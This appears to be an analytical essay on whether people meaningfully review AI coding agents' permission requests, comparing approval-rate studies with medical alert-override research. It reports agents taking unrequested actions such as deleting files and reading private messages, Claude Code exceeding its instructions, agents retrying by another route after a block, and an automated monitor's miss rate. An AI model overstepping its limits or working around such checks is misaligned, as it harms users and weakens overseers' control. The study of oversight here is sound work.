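Anthropic's earlier article reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither article gives the number of prompts or users, so it is unclear whether people became more permissive or the company counted differently.

The denominator also leaves out many actions that users allowed in advance, because those actions no longer trigger a prompt. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands or to skip permission checks altogether, and 62% have done one or the other for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Published override rates that cover only interruptive alerts have a similar gap.

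Independent researchers have mostly asked developers about their habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of agent action, from reading passwords and other secrets to connecting to the internet (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the developers surveyed, 130 (64%) often approved at least one type without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (64 of 105, or 61%).

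Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not notice their inattention or may not want to admit it, so it could be more common than they reported.

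An experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, avoids that problem. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them. In the group that had to approve or reject every action, 34 people made 238 decisions about the seven unrequested actions and approved them 96 times.

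| What people were deciding on | Denominator | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission prompts, earlier figure | Not published | 93% |
| Claude Code permission prompts, August 2026 | Not published | 97% |
| Claude Code plans, August 2026 | Not published | 61% |
| Simulated assistant, necessary actions | 374 decisions by 34 people | 94.1% |
| Simulated assistant, unrequested actions | 238 decisions by 34 people | 40.3% |

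The participants clearly distinguished between the two kinds of action. Some approvals of unrequested actions were also reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. More worryingly, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

### What a high approval rate can't show

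Many users may be clicking reflexively, as Anthropic argues a 97% approval rate suggests, but the rate doesn't establish it, just as a high override rate doesn't show careless prescribing. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who rejected every dangerous request and nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests.

Someone who denied 3% of requests at random would also match Anthropic's figure, but would let almost every dangerous one through.

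The company also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that people read plans more attentively, because a user may reject a plan just to change one detail, while most individual commands need no correction.

Rising approval is just as ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. (These rates are much lower than Anthropic's partly because many reviews contain only comments.) Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall.

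Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation because reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show whether reviewers became more careless or had good reason to trust the code.

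### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Telling appropriate approvals from mistaken ones requires knowing which requests people should have refused. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task, and at some point the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

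This is better evidence of inattention than any approval rate, and the decline is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention. The decline may also partly reflect which testers had reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

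Anthropic used the study to support a commercial decision. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks most risky actions instead of the user. The model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In its earlier article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

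Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unrequested actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had only 18 decisions to make, each with a plain-language description, and seven of the 18 actions were outside the task. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these features contributed most to the higher rate.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include some hiring software and some medical devices but not ordinarily a coding agent. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

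These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk requirements until December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The record on alert overrides suggests that these abilities are necessary but not enough. Doctors have always been able to cancel an order after an interaction alert, yet reviewers in Slight and colleagues' study still judged nearly a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize oversight rules in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

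Knowing about the risks may also be a weak safeguard on its own. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 103 of the 147 developers (70%) who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, as did 20 of the 46 (43%) who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems. This doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

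### Medication alerts as a warning about AI

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose that organisations watch for signs of this, such as a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less often. They take the idea from Ancker and colleagues' study of alerts in New York health centers.

That study offers limited support because it compared clinicians' averages and its clearest results concerned reminders, not drug alerts. A falling rate of disagreement might also mean that the agent had improved, as with the code reviewers.

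Other writers reach a similar conclusion without relying on fatigue. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to guarantee the safe use of AI in medicine, and they suggest designs that would support it. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes the researcher Raj Ratwani on a study of AI-drafted messages in which physicians missed an error 75% of the time. The physicians were checking a finished text, so dismissing too many pop-ups can't explain the missed errors.

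One reply is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and some already seem to be doing so. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The interruptions are encouraging, but they can replace approval only if they come before the damage.

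Better explanations and logs are another proposed solution. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. In the Rotterdam interviews, longer alert texts changed few opinions, though respondents valued advice on what to do.

Alerts also have benefits that an override rate doesn't capture. The Hospitalist's *AI Alerts Versus Clinical Judgment* argues that alerts make noticing a problem depend less on one person's vigilance and leave a record of when a concern arose, which a hospital can study later. That is a good argument for logging what a system flags, which can be done without interrupting someone each time.

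*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) draws a more optimistic lesson from the same medical literature. It argues that clinicians' overrides contain information about their preferences and that developers should use them to train clinical AI. This could work where overrides reflect considered judgment, but elsewhere the AI would learn clinicians' habits along with their reasons, as alert filters trained on overrides do. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals of an agent's requests as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

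Mitchell and colleagues describe how the problem could then reinforce itself. If developers train an agent on approvals from inattentive users, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that users scrutinize even less. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not an observed effect.

### What share of referrals is correct?

The research on alert overrides suggests four questions to ask about any system that refers decisions to people. The first is what share of its referrals deserve attention. In medicine, often between one in six and one in four alerts did, and the share was far lower when researchers counted only actual harm.

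A system that requests permission for every command does much worse, because the share of correct referrals is simply the share of commands that are dangerous. Anthropic's error rates allow a comparison. Its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous ones. The table applies those rates to invented frequencies of danger:

| Dangerous actions | Correct share if the user sees every request | Correct share if the check flags actions first |
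|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

The idea that people would respond better to the filtered requests is inferred from medicine, and the only direct test among these AI studies doesn't support it. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten, which raised the unrequested share of referred actions from 39% to 70%. Participants stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% when every action needed their approval. At Bayview, too, removing thousands of interaction alerts didn't make doctors heed other warnings more. But 18 actions are too few to tire anyone, so Yan's experiment can't show what filtering would do over months.

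### Does anyone check the responses against outcomes?

The need to audit people's responses is inferred from medicine, where researchers could tell good overrides from bad ones only by reading charts. Wu and colleagues found that such audits are lacking in AI, where only 41 of the 203 developers they surveyed (20%) said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Anthropic compared outcomes in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the mode.

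An organisation that uses an AI system can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting a harmless fake one among real requests. A hospital would find this hard to justify with a real patient's prescription. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, but note that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

### Who may retire a rule?

In hospitals, a committee usually decides whether to turn off an alert, partly because the doctors who most need it may be the first to dismiss it. A user of a coding agent can often turn off approval requests in one click. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. These were all reports of problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to a problem.

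One inference from medicine is that someone other than the tired user should control the most dangerous permissions. Wu and colleagues provide some support from AI. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

Letting users write their own rules in advance didn't solve this problem in Yan's experiment. In a third group, 35 people set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about.

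### What does a delay cost?

In Philadelphia, a nearly hard stop delayed urgent treatment for four patients. By contrast, Anthropic reports that wrongly blocking a coding agent's action usually leads to only a single retry, because the agent looks for another route.

Under the earlier break-even rule, if wrongly blocking a harmless action does a hundredth of the damage that blocking a dangerous one prevents, blocking is worthwhile as long as fewer than 99% of the blocked actions are harmless. At the rates in the table, 83% of them would be harmless if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and 98% if one in 10,000 were. The automated check would be worthwhile in both cases, though only narrowly in the second.

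That result wouldn't carry over to an AI system that orders urgent treatment or controls a power grid, where a short delay can cause serious harm. This is an inference from medicine. Designers of such systems also have to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. When nobody answered the prescription software in Shanghai, it issued the prescription.
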